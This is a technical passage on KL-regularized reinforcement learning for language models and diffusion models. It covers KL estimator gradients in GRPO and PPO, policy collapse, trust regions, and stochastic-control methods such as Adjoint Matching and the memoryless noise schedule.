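The exact next-token rule needs the desirability $z$ of each possible continuation. Estimating $z$ by sampling from the reference model takes about $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ samples, as with other path-integral estimates, where KL is the tilted distribution's divergence from the reference model. Chatterjee and Diaconis also proved that with substantially fewer samples, the estimate is usually too low.

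Suppose rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and $\beta = 0.2$. The tilted distribution is then 12.5 nats from the reference model, so a good estimate of $z$ takes roughly 270,000 samples. With 1,000 samples, there is an even chance that none scores above 3.2, and responses below 3.2 contribute less than 4% of the true $z$. The sample variance does not reliably reveal this error, because it leaves out the same missing responses. The true variance can greatly overstate the number of samples needed. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) points out that a few enormous weights can dominate it, and in this example it would suggest about 70 billion samples.

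Sampling exactly from the optimum would require such estimates for many candidate tokens at every step, and again for every new prompt. Training instead adjusts one network by gradient steps, so that what it learns on some prompts carries over to others. Zhao describes PPO as one approximate optimizer for the KL-regularized objective.

### KL estimators and their gradients

The penalty has to be estimated too, usually from the sampled tokens alone. If $\ell = \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the log ratio for a sampled token, the three common estimators, which John Schulman described in an informal note, are

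$$k_1 = \ell, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12\ell^2, \qquad k_3 = e^{-\ell} - 1 + \ell.$$

The average of $k_1$ is exactly the KL divergence, but individual values are noisy and can be negative. $k_2$ is never negative, but its average differs from the KL divergence. $k_3$ adds to $k_1$ a term that averages zero, which keeps the average correct, makes every value nonnegative and usually reduces the noise. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives these properties as the reason GRPO uses $k_3$.

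In the first section's example, the reference model gives reply A 90% of the time and reply B 10%, while the policy gives each 50%. The true divergence is 0.51 nats.

| | Value for A | Value for B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | −0.59 | 1.61 | 0.51 |
| $k_2$ | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.73 |
| $k_3$ | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.51 |

An estimator with the right average can still have the wrong gradient. Changing the policy changes the value of $k$ for each sample and also changes which samples appear, so the full gradient has two terms:

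$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[k] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[k\,\nabla\log\pi].$$

Code that adds $k$ to the loss and differentiates it computes only the first term, while code that subtracts $k$ from the reward as a fixed number computes only the second. In the same example, the correct gradient with respect to the log odds of reply B is 0.55.

| | In the loss | In the reward |
|---|---|---|
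| $k_1$ | 0 | 0.55 |
| $k_2$ | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| $k_3$ | 0.40 | 0.15 |

Tang and Munos (2025) showed in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that the pattern is general. Putting $k_1$ in the loss adds noise but no penalty on average. The biased estimator $k_2$ gives the right gradient when placed in the loss. GRPO uses $k_3$ in the loss, which for a single choice gives the gradient of the forward KL. This penalty comes entirely from the term that was added to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by some factor keeps $k_3$ a correct estimate of the divergence but scales the penalty by the same factor.

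So the code pushes the model toward a different optimum. In the earlier example with two solution methods and $\beta = 0.1$, the reverse-KL optimum gives wrong answers 0.02% of the time, and the forward-KL optimum gives them 7.7% of the time.

A loss computed token by token adds another error in long responses, even with $k_2$. It ignores how each token affects the divergence at later tokens by determining which texts the policy goes on to visit. In control terms, it includes the immediate cost but omits the cost-to-go. Putting $k_1$ in the reward avoids the problem if each token's return includes all the penalties that come after it.

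### What the wrong gradient does in practice

Shah and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, with $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1. Runs with $k_1$ in the loss were often unstable. Every run with $k_3$ in the reward collapsed partly or completely.

The two-reply example suggests why. Suppose the policy gives reply B only 2% of the time, against the reference model's 10%. A correct penalty should encourage B, and $k_1$ does, because its value for B is −1.6. But $k_3$ is never negative. Its value is 2.4 for B and nearly zero for A, so subtracting it from the reward makes B rarer still and pushes the policy further from the reference model.

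The other two combinations, $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ in the loss, were stable. At $\beta = 0.05$, Qwen did better with $k_1$ in the reward than with $k_3$ in the loss, with relative gains of 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions. For Llama, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. Adding either estimator to both the reward and the loss, which also gives the correct gradient, did better than $k_3$ in the loss alone.

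These gains may come partly from a weaker penalty, so they don't show that a more accurate penalty is better in itself. Two penalties with the same $\beta$ can differ in actual strength. In both stable setups, the model's accuracy fell as $\beta$ rose, and in a test on predicting the behavior of code, training with no penalty did best. Comparing the best $\beta$ for each setup, or runs with equal divergence, would separate the effects of strength and accuracy. When samples came from an outdated policy, none of the four combinations had an exactly correct gradient. Both stable setups still prevented failures that occurred without any penalty, and $k_1$ in the reward again scored higher than $k_3$ in the loss.

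Such off-policy training must reweight the old samples by $\pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that produced them. *DeepSeek-V3.2* multiplies $k_3$ by this ratio before differentiating, so the ratio's own gradient supplies the missing second term for each token. Without the correction, a token that the policy gives a thousandth of its reference probability gets a weight of about 1,000 in the update. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fixes the same mismatch in GRPO and reports scores up to 6 percentage points higher than DAPO's on competition mathematics. The method also changes the clipping and updates the reference model during training, so the KL correction may account for only part of the gain.

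According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), $k_2$ in the loss also becomes biased off-policy, though generally less than the other estimators. The paper suggests reporting the value of $k_3$ but using the gradient of $k_2$. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compared all three estimators on Sudoku, using language models that generate text by removing noise rather than writing left to right. These models can only estimate their own log-probabilities, and the exponential in $k_3$ magnifies the errors. Training was stable with $k_2$, but with $k_1$ the reward fluctuated widely and then fell to zero.

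The problem persists even though it is known. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from November, says that nearly every GRPO implementation still puts $k_3$ in the loss. It recommends moving the penalty to the reward and reporting which estimator was used, and where, whenever results are published.

### Models that cannot represent the target

With a correct gradient, training minimizes the policy's divergence from the tilted distribution, but only among policies the network can represent. The exact next-token rule may require more computation than a network can do in one pass, because choosing even the first token well depends on how likely each choice is to lead to a response that passes the check.

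*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) studies this in a problem with only 27 possible outputs, so the results have no sampling noise. Each output is a string of three tokens from $\{0,1,2\}$, and it is valid if the first and last tokens match. The policy is a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the previous one, so its choice of the third token cannot depend directly on the first.

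At $\beta = 0.02$, averaged over eight random reference models, the trained policy's outputs were valid 99.6% of the time, but its entropy was only 0.23 nats. Dymetman compares this policy with the filtered model, which is the reference model conditioned on validity. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. By this measure, the filtered and tilted distributions are practically identical at this $\beta$. The trained policy was 0.70 from the filtered model, although there is a bigram policy only about 0.36 from it.

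The collapsed policy scores better on the objective than policies that cover more of the target. At $\beta = 0.02$, a policy that always produces invalid outputs is about 50 nats further from the tilted distribution than an otherwise similar policy that always produces valid ones. The bigram policy that best covers the valid outputs, as measured by forward KL, produces them only 43% of the time. This puts it at least 27 nats from the tilted distribution, while the collapsed policy is one or two nats away. Reverse KL barely penalizes missing outputs, so a limited model scores best by producing the few valid strings it can produce reliably.

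But the model's limits explain only part of the collapse. A bigram model can copy its first token twice, which gives 000, 111 or 222, all valid. In Dymetman's main example, these three strings together have about half of the filtered model's probability, and 000 alone has a third. A policy that mixes the three in their reference proportions writes only valid strings, as does one that always writes 000, but the mixture is closer to the reference model, so its objective is higher at every $\beta$. Gradient ascent still ended at 000 for small $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.02$ the two policies' objectives differ by less than 0.01, which is too little to move the policy away from 000 once it has concentrated there.

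Dymetman found the same kind of failure in a model that can represent the filtered distribution. At small $\beta$, the model collapsed when training started from the reference model, but much less when training started from the solution for a moderate $\beta$. Lowering the penalty gradually may therefore work better than starting with a weak one, at least in problems like this.

### Training speed and the variance of the reward

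Suppose the reference model produces a good output once in a million samples. That output has a reward of 1, and all others have a reward of 0. At $\beta = 0.05$, the exact optimum produces the good output 99.8% of the time. But the formula for the optimum doesn't account for how long training takes, and a training run with a few samples per prompt will probably never generate the good output.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, relate training time to the variance of the proxy reward over the initial policy's outputs. They prove that raising any expected reward by a fixed amount takes a time of at least order

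$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

The average is over training prompts, and the result assumes very small steps and exact gradients. Cutting the reward variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. This bound doesn't depend on how accurately the reward model ranks the outputs. If the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to generate, the gradient is small, and the proof shows that it can't grow quickly.

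One experiment used a strong reward model as the true reward. A second version of that model, with the same ranking but smaller differences between scores, served as a perfectly accurate proxy with a variance of 0.11. Five ordinary proxies had variances from 0.31 to 0.63 and correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs. A 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model improved much more slowly with the perfectly accurate proxy than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the ordinary proxies raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself.

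After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the proxy's variance and −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's outputs. The correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was higher, at 0.94. The data cover only a handful of reward models, one of them built to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly, so the negative sign means little. With longer training, the less accurate proxies leveled off sooner and could start to lower the true reward. But developers commonly run RLHF for only a few epochs, so the reward model that improves the policy faster can give the better result even if it is less accurate.

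Gradient training also favors outputs that are already common. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* derives this for a policy with one adjustable score (a logit) per outcome, trained on expected reward without a KL term. If $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ is its reward minus the current average,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i\,a_i - p_j\,a_j.$$

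The idealized training described earlier, which follows the tilted path, would have $a_i - a_j$ on the right-hand side. The extra factors of $p$ in the equation above make a common outcome gain faster than a rare one with the same reward. In the example where the reference model uses a common method 20% of the time, a rare one 1%, and otherwise answers wrongly, the ratio between the methods stays at 20 to 1 along the tilted path. Under the equation above, it grows to about 370 to 1 by the time accuracy reaches 99%. A KL penalty would eventually restore the ratio, but at small $\beta$ its effect is weak and training may end first. Real networks share weights between outputs, so their numbers will differ.

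Training can leave rare bad outputs too likely, because it directly lowers their probability only when it samples them. Zhao and colleagues trained the small model DistilGPT2 to continue "This man is a" with two tokens, so they could calculate the total probability of offensive continuations. PPO and a simpler RL method reduced this probability quickly, then made little further progress. A method that searched for low-reward outputs kept reducing it, with almost the same average reward.

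### Limits measured from the previous policy

PPO and GRPO clip the ratio between the new policy's probabilities and those of the policy that generated the current samples. Trust-region methods like these are meant to keep each update within the range where its estimates are reliable. They make training steadier without changing its goal.

The difference is clearest in an exact version, where each new policy maximizes expected reward minus $1/s$ times its KL divergence from the previous policy. This resets the reference model at every step, so after $k$ steps the policy is the optimum for $\beta = 1/(ks)$. The effective $\beta$ keeps falling as training continues.

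When each step is small, it is also easy to miss how far the policy has moved in total. With Gaussian rewards of standard deviation 1 and $s = 0.1$, each step has a divergence of only 0.005 nats, but after 40 steps the policy is 8 nats from the original model. A penalty on divergence from the original model grows as the policy moves away, so the policy stops at a definite point.

Clipping is cruder than this exact version. It removes the incentive to change a sampled token's probability by more than a set amount, often 20%, in one round of updates. At 20% per round, a token's probability can still rise from 0.1% to 50% in about 34 rounds. *DeepSeek-V3.2* adds a safeguard that ignores poor responses if the current policy has diverged too far from the one that sampled them. Like clipping, this safeguard depends on the distance from a recent policy, part of which comes from small numerical differences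 between the software that generates text and the software that trains the model.

PPO and GRPO correct for old samples using only the current token's probability ratio, and *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* proves that this introduces a bias. An unbiased correction would multiply the ratios of all tokens up to the current one, but that product is extremely noisy for long texts.

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, call PPO's treatment of the KL penalty ad hoc and build an alternative that learns the value of each token with the penalty included. Their method matched PPO on the regularized objective for summarization and dialogue, and a language-model judge preferred its outputs. We can't tell from this tie how close either method came to the objective's maximum.

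### Measuring the remaining gap

The identity for the objective turns this into a measurement. For one prompt, it says

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) = \log z(x) - \frac{J(\pi)}{\beta}.$$

We can estimate $J(\pi)$ from the policy's samples, so only $\log z$ is difficult to compute. For pass/fail rewards, it requires only the reference model's success rate $p$, since $z = 1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}$. Suppose $p = 0.2$, $\beta = 0.1$, and the trained policy succeeds 90% of the time at a divergence of 4 nats from the reference model. Its objective is $0.9 - 0.4 = 0.5$ and the maximum is $\beta \log z \approx 0.84$, so the policy is $(0.84 - 0.5)/0.1 = 3.4$ nats from the optimum. With many prompts, we must calculate $\log z$ for each one and then average.

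For learned rewards, estimating $z$ from the reference model again requires exponentially many samples. Too few samples usually make $z$ too small, so the policy seems closer to the optimum than it is. Comparing two runs with the same reward, $\beta$ and reference model avoids the need to estimate $z$. The run with the lower objective $J$ is further from the optimum by exactly the difference in $J$ divided by $\beta$, and its total gap is at least that large.

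A check that takes less compute uses the fact that, at the optimum, $r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ has the same value for every response to a prompt. If the value varies among the policy's samples, the policy is not optimal. However, the check can't detect responses the policy never produces. A policy that always writes 000 passes because there is only one response to compare.

Tang and Munos measured the policy's distance from the optimum in a problem small enough to calculate the tilted distribution exactly. When training started from the reference model and used the correct KL gradient, the policy approached the optimum but stopped at a distance that shrank with more samples per update. With $k_3$ in the loss, more samples did not remove the gap, and the policy converged to the forward-KL optimum instead.

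## Diffusion fine-tuning as continuous-time control

A diffusion model's sampler draws its own starting noise, whereas a language model is given its prompt. The most obvious control problem leaves that noise unchanged, so even a diffusion model trained to the problem's optimum generally does not sample from the tilted distribution.

### The sampler as a stochastic differential equation

Let time run from 0, where the array $X_0$ is pure Gaussian noise, to 1, where $X_1$ is the finished output. With very short steps, sampling follows a stochastic differential equation:

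$$dX_t = b(X_t,t)\,dt + \sigma(t)\,dB_t.$$

The drift $b$, which comes from the network, is the average direction of motion. $B$ is Brownian motion, and $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise.

The noise strength is a free choice. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, write diffusion and flow models as one family in which every $\sigma$ gives the same output distribution, provided the network is perfectly trained. If $v$ is the velocity of the noiseless sampler and $p_t$ the distribution of $X_t$, the drift is

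$$b = v + \tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla\log p_t.$$

The gradient $\nabla\log p_t$, called the score, points toward more probable arrays. Noise spreads the arrays out, and the extra drift pulls them back by the same amount. We can compute the score from the network's output, so we can use one trained network for all of these samplers.

Fine-tuning adds a control $u$ to the drift:

$$dX_t = \big(b(X_t,t) + \sigma(t)\,u(X_t,t)\big)\,dt + \sigma(t)\,dB_t.$$

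With $u=0$ this is the reference model. Noise and control act in the same directions, as linearly solvable control requires.

### Girsanov's theorem and the path KL

Over a short step of length $h$, both samplers draw the next array from a Gaussian with variance $h\sigma^2$ in every coordinate, and their means differ by $h\sigma u$. If $\Delta B$ is the noise that the fine-tuned sampler draws, the log ratio of the two densities at the resulting array is $u\cdot\Delta B + \tfrac12 h\|u\|^2$. Adding this up over the steps and letting $h$ go to zero gives Girsanov's theorem for two processes with the same starting distribution:

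$$\log\frac{dP^u}{dP^{\text{ref}}}(X) = \int_0^1 u\cdot dB_t + \frac12\int_0^1\|u\|^2\,dt.$$

The noise has mean zero whatever the current array is, so the first integral averages to zero. What remains is the path KL, the divergence between the two distributions over whole trajectories:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P^u\,\|\,P^{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{P^u}\Big[\frac12\int_0^1\|u(X_t,t)\|^2\,dt\Big].$$

A control of length 2 throughout sampling therefore gives a path KL of 2 nats. The averaging step can fail if the control grows too fast. *Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control* (Tang, 2024) states the conditions under which the step is valid. It is sufficient for $\exp(\tfrac12\int\|u\|^2dt)$ to have a finite average.

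A given change $\delta = \sigma u$ in the drift increases the KL by $\|\delta\|^2/2\sigma^2$ per unit of time. For real samplers, which take finite steps, *Stochastic Control for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (Han, Razaviyayn and Xu, 2024) shows that each step contributes a weighted squared difference between the two models' scores. Training code can therefore compute the penalty at each visited array from the two networks' outputs, without the sampled log ratios that cause problems in language-model training.

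### The optimal drift and guidance

The control problem is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r(X_1) - \frac{\beta}{2}\int_0^1\|u\|^2\,dt\Big].$$

This is Kappen's problem with a reward only at the end, so its desirability function is the reference model's average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ from the current array, and its gradient gives the optimal control:

$$z(x,t) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r(X_1)/\beta}\,\big|\,X_t=x\big], \qquad u^*(x,t) = \sigma(t)\,\nabla\log z(x,t).$$

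The drift therefore gains $\sigma^2\nabla\log z$.

Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control*, warn against a tempting shortcut. The score of the tilted distribution is the reference model's score plus $\nabla r/\beta$, so one might add $\nabla r(X_t)/\beta$ to the score at every step. This is correct only at the final time. For example, suppose the output is a single standard Gaussian number, the reward equals the output, and $X_t = (1-t)\varepsilon + tX_1$ with independent Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$. Then

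$$\nabla\log z(x,t) = \frac{1}{\beta}\cdot\frac{t}{t^2+(1-t)^2}.$$

At $t=0.1$ this is $0.12/\beta$, so the shortcut's $1/\beta$ is about eight times too strong. An early array is mostly noise, and moving it has little effect on the finished output.

Classifier guidance is a special case of the optimal drift. It steers an image model toward a class, such as "dog", by adding the gradient of $\log P(\text{class}\mid x_t)$ during sampling, without fine-tuning. If we choose the reward so that $\exp(r(x_1)/\beta) = P(\text{class}\mid x_1)$, averaging over the reference model's completions gives $z(x,t) = P(\text{class}\mid X_t = x)$. If the classifier is accurate on noisy images, classifier guidance with a guidance scale of 1 is therefore the optimal control for this reward.

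For general rewards, a common approximation trains a network to predict the final reward from a noisy array and uses the drift

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\beta}\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[r(X_1)\,\big|\,X_t = x\big].$$

This replaces the exponential average with an ordinary one. It is exact in the Gaussian example, where the spread of possible outputs is the same from every array. In general, it omits the optimal controller's bias toward arrays whose outcomes vary more. Tang notes that the approximation's accuracy is unclear.

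### The initial value function bias

For a fixed starting array $x_0$, the formulas for language models carry over with $x_0$ in the role of the prompt. The optimal sampler tilts the outputs that this start can lead to, and divides by that start's own normalizing constant. Averaging over the starting noise gives

$$p^*(x_1) = \int p_{\text{ref}}(x_0,x_1)\,\frac{e^{r(x_1)/\beta}}{z(x_0,0)}\,dx_0.$$

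If $z(x_0,0)$ were the same for every start, this would be the tilted distribution. Otherwise, the division removes the advantage of better starts, because the controller can improve the outcome from each start but can't make good starts more common. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call this the initial value function bias, and suspect that it explains why developers have seldom used KL regularization for diffusion models.

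We can reproduce the bias in the two-letter example by letting a fair coin choose the first letter while the model chooses only the second. At $\beta=0.5$ the tilted distribution gives "ab" a probability of 0.71. The model writes b after a with probability 0.88, but the first letter is a only half the time, so "ab" has probability 0.44. The other three strings have equal rewards and should be equally likely, but "aa" has probability 0.06 while "ba" and "bb" have 0.25 each. Lowering $\beta$ can't fix this, because the probability of "ab" never exceeds one half.

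For a continuous example, let $X_0$ and $X_1$ be standard Gaussians with correlation $\rho$ under the reference model, and let $r(x)=x$. The tilted distribution is a Gaussian with mean $1/\beta$ and variance 1. From a given start, the reference model's output has mean $\rho x_0$ and variance $1-\rho^2$. Tilting a Gaussian by $e^{x/\beta}$ moves its mean by its variance divided by $\beta$, so the controlled output from that start has mean

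$$\rho x_0 + \frac{1-\rho^2}{\beta}.$$

Averaged over starting points, the output has mean $(1-\rho^2)/\beta$, and its variance is still 1. At $\rho = 0.8$ the mean moves only 36% of the intended distance. For a deterministic sampler, $\rho = 1$ and the mean doesn't move, since the starting point determines the output.

The correlation depends on how much noise the sampler adds. For a flow model on the straight path $X_t=(1-t)X_0+tX_1$ between two standard Gaussians, solving the sampler's equation with constant noise $\sigma$ gives a correlation of $\rho = \exp(-\pi\sigma^2/4)$.

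| Noise $\sigma$ | Correlation $\rho$ | Share of the intended distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 79% |
| 2 | 0.04 | 99.8% |

With a linear reward, the bias is equivalent to setting $\beta$ too high, so a developer could correct it by lowering $\beta$. The two-letter example shows that lowering $\beta$ cannot always correct the bias.

### Learning the starting distribution

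Uehara and colleagues remove the bias by letting training change the starting noise too. The penalty then includes the KL divergence of the new starting distribution from the old one, and the best starting distribution is

$$\nu^*(x_0) \propto p_0(x_0)\,z(x_0,0),$$

where $p_0$ is the original Gaussian. Good starts become more common by exactly the factor that the division had removed, so $z(x_0,0)$ cancels and the output follows the tilted distribution. In the Gaussian example the mean of the start moves to $\rho/\beta$. At $\rho=0.8$ this contributes 64% of the intended distance, and the control contributes the other 36%.

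Their method, ELEGANT, has three stages:

1. Run the reference model from many starts, record the rewards, and train a network to predict the value $\beta\log z(x_0,0)$ of a start. Averaging $\exp(r/\beta)$ is numerically unstable at small $\beta$, so they recommend predicting the reward itself. The prediction differs from the value only by a constant if the randomness in the reward doesn't depend on the start.
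2. Train a second diffusion process to produce good starts, using the predicted value as its reward. A Gaussian with a learned mean would be simpler, but the best starting distribution may have several peaks.
3. Train the main drift, drawing starts from the second process.

The second process starts from one fixed point instead of random noise, so it has only one normalizing constant and avoids the same bias. However, it requires another learned sampler and a value estimate whose errors carry over into the starting distribution.

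### The memoryless noise schedule

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues keep the starting noise and remove its influence on the output. If $X_0$ and $X_1$ are independent under the reference model, every start has the same distribution of outputs, $z(x_0,0)$ is constant, and the bias disappears. They call such a sampler memoryless. For the straight path, the memoryless noise schedule is

$$\sigma(t) = \sqrt{\frac{2(1-t)}{t}}.$$

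The noise falls from infinity at the start to 4.2 at $t=0.1$, 1.4 at $t=0.5$, 0.5 at $t=0.9$ and zero at the end. The strong early noise makes the output independent of the starting point, and the weak late noise lets the output settle. The original sampler for denoising diffusion models (DDPM) is already memoryless in the limit of short steps. Developers sample most current models without noise, so they have to switch to the memoryless schedule for fine-tuning.

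Other schedules with enough early noise also make the start and the output independent, and in the table constant noise of $\sigma = 2$ nearly does. But the paper's main theorem shows that only the memoryless schedule lets developers change the sampler after fine-tuning. The optimal control reweights trajectories by their final reward alone, so it leaves the distribution of $X_t$ given $X_1$ unchanged. Under the memoryless schedule, that distribution is the one used in pretraining, where $X_t$ is a mixture of the output and fresh noise. The optimal fine-tuned network is therefore the one that pretraining on the tilted distribution would have produced, so it works with any sampler, including a deterministic one.

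In a one-dimensional test, fine-tuning with constant noise led to the wrong distribution, while the memoryless schedule reproduced the tilted one.

### Adjoint Matching

With the right schedule, the remaining problem is to find $u^*$. The most direct method differentiates the objective through the whole simulated trajectory. This takes a lot of memory unless one solves a separate equation for the gradient, and training can be unstable because the objective is far from convex. Another approach fits $u$ to the optimal control by least squares, using importance weights to imitate samples from the optimal process. Its objective is convex, but the variance of the weights grows exponentially with the dimension, which is very high for images.

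Adjoint Matching is a least-squares method without weights. It builds on the adjoint state $a(t)$, the gradient of the remaining cost with respect to $X_t$ along one trajectory, with the noise held fixed. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns it into a cost, so $a(1) = -\nabla r(X_1)/\beta$. Going backward in time, the adjoint state follows

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -\Big[(\nabla b)^{\mathsf T}a + (\nabla u)^{\mathsf T}(\sigma a + u)\Big].$$

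The optimal control satisfies $u^*(x,t) = -\sigma\,\mathbb{E}[a(t)\mid X_t = x]$, so at the optimum $\sigma a+u$ averages to zero for every array. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues therefore drop the second term. The result is the lean adjoint equation:

$$\frac{d\tilde a}{dt} = -\big(\nabla b(X_t,t)\big)^{\mathsf T}\tilde a, \qquad \tilde a(1) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\nabla r(X_1).$$

It carries the reward gradient backward through the frozen reference model and doesn't need derivatives of the control. The training loss is

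$$\mathcal{L}(u) = \frac12\int_0^1\big\|u(X_t,t)+\sigma(t)\,\tilde a(t)\big\|^2\,dt.$$

For a flow model on the straight path, each training round has four steps.

1. Draw trajectories from the current fine-tuned model with the memoryless schedule.
2. Compute the reward gradient at each finished output.
3. Solve the lean adjoint equation backward along each trajectory.
4. Holding the trajectories and $\tilde a$ fixed, adjust the velocity $v_\theta$ to reduce the sum over time steps of

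$$\Big\|\frac{2}{\sigma}\big(v_\theta - v_{\text{ref}}\big) + \sigma\,\tilde a\Big\|^2.$$

Differentiating the path-integral formula for $z$ shows why this finds the right control. When the reference model generates the rest of the path from $X_t$, $-\tilde a(t)$ is the gradient of $r(X_1)/\beta$ with respect to $X_t$. Averaging $-\tilde a$ over reference trajectories with weights proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$ gives $\nabla\log z$. The optimal sampler already generates trajectories in these proportions, so an unweighted average over its trajectories gives the same result. Away from the optimum the unweighted average is wrong, but the paper proves that the optimal control is the loss's only critical point. Training therefore avoids the exponential number of samples needed to reweight reference trajectories. The proof assumes $u$ can be any function, so a network with limited capacity can still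 get stuck at another control.

Adjoint Matching needs a reward with a gradient. A learned image scorer has one, but a pass/fail check does not.

### Path KL and marginal KL

The tilted distribution is the optimum for a penalty on the marginal KL, the divergence between the distributions of final outputs alone. Girsanov's theorem gives the path KL instead. By the chain rule for KL divergence,

$$\text{path KL} = \text{marginal KL} + \mathbb{E}_{x_1}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P^u(\cdot\mid x_1)\,\|\,P^{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x_1)\big)\Big].$$

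The last term measures changes in how the sampler reaches a given output, and it is never negative. It is zero for a language model that writes all of its response, because the finished text records every step. A finished image doesn't show which trajectory led to it, so the term can be positive for a diffusion model.

The initial value function bias follows from this difference. In the Gaussian example with $\rho = 0.8$ and $\beta = 1$, the biased optimum has a path KL of 0.18 nats and a marginal KL of 0.065 nats. The penalty is therefore about 2.8 times the marginal KL, so the optimal sampler changes the output distribution less than intended.

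Under both remedies, the optimal sampler reweights trajectories only by $e^{r(X_1)/\beta}$. Uehara and colleagues show that it then preserves the reference model's "bridges", the distributions of trajectories that end at a given output, so the last term is zero and the two divergences are equal. They can still differ for a partly trained model, so a measured path KL is only an upper bound on the KL between the output distributions.

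### Rejection sampling for the marginal KL

*Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque et al., 2025) regularizes the marginal KL without calculating it. The marginal KL is intractable for a diffusion model because computing the probability of a finished image requires summing the probabilities of all the trajectories that lead to it. The paper's framework, GRAFT, generates finished images with the reference model, accepts some according to their rewards, and trains on the accepted ones with the ordinary denoising loss.

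If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$, accepting each image with probability $\exp((r-r_{\max})/\beta)$ gives exact samples from the tilted distribution, as in the earlier example with strings. The starting noise causes no bias because acceptance depends only on the final image. The method's weakness is its low acceptance rate, which is about one image in 100 when rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.01$.

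In practice, developers usually keep the best $K$ of $M$ samples. Anil and colleagues prove that the accepted samples then follow the exact optimum for a different reward $\hat r$, with

$$\frac{\hat r(x)}{\beta} = \log P(\text{accept}\mid x).$$

Keeping one of $M$ samples is best-of-$M$, for which the formula gives the log-quantile reward derived earlier. Keeping all $M$ gives no tilt, so the choice of $K$ and $M$ replaces $\beta$.

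The rule also covers acceptance that depends on more than the reward. For molecules that are either stable or unstable, the paper proposes accepting only one copy of each stable structure. This implies a higher reward for rarer structures, which counteracts the loss of diversity.

A variant, P-GRAFT, applies the same selection to arrays denoised only up to an intermediate time $t$, and gives each array the reward of the output it led to. Training covers only the steps up to $t$, and the reference model runs the rest. With exact acceptance, the selected arrays have a distribution proportional to $p_t(x)\,z(x,t)$, which is also the optimal controller's distribution at time $t$. But the remaining steps are uncontrolled, so the outputs are less strongly tilted than the optimal controller's. In the Gaussian example with the memoryless schedule, selecting at $t=0.5$ moves the final mean half the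 intended distance.

The argument for accepting this loss is that earlier distributions are closer to Gaussian noise and therefore easier to learn. But an early array gives little information about its final reward. For molecule stability, the average variance of the reward given the current array was 0.134 at the start of sampling, 0.131 halfway through, and 0.085 with a quarter of the steps left. The best intermediate time balances ease of learning against information about the reward.

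### Existence, errors and convergence

Tang makes the continuous-time argument rigorous. If the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation has a smooth solution that doesn't grow too fast, and the control it implies is admissible, then that solution is the optimal value function. This result assumes that a smooth solution exists. Tang expects one under suitable conditions on the reward and the sampler, but doesn't work out those conditions.

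He also bounds the effect of an imperfect control. Let $\eta$ be the largest root-mean-square error in the drift at any time, averaged over trajectories of the optimal process. If the starting distribution is correct, the total variation distance between the generated and tilted distributions is at most

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\sqrt{\int_0^1\frac{dt}{\sigma(t)^2}}.$$

A drift error of 0.1 changes the probability of any event by at most 0.05 when $\sigma = 1$, but the bound rises to 0.5 when $\sigma = 0.1$, which makes it almost useless. For the memoryless schedule on the straight path, the integral in the bound is infinite because the noise vanishes at the end of sampling. A useful guarantee would require the drift error to shrink toward the end too.

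Han and colleagues treat discrete time, with a DDPM sampler and a fixed Gaussian start. They prove that a unique optimal control exists if the penalty at each step is large enough, roughly

$$\beta_t > \sigma_t^2\,L_{t+1},$$

where $\sigma_t^2$ is the noise variance of the step and $L_{t+1}$ limits how fast the gradient of the next step's value function can change. Todorov's controller needs no such condition, because it can choose any distribution over next states. Here it can only shift the mean of a Gaussian. If the value function has two equal peaks on either side of the current mean and the penalty is weak, shifting left and shifting right can be equally good, so the optimum isn't unique. A strong enough penalty makes the problem at each step concave.

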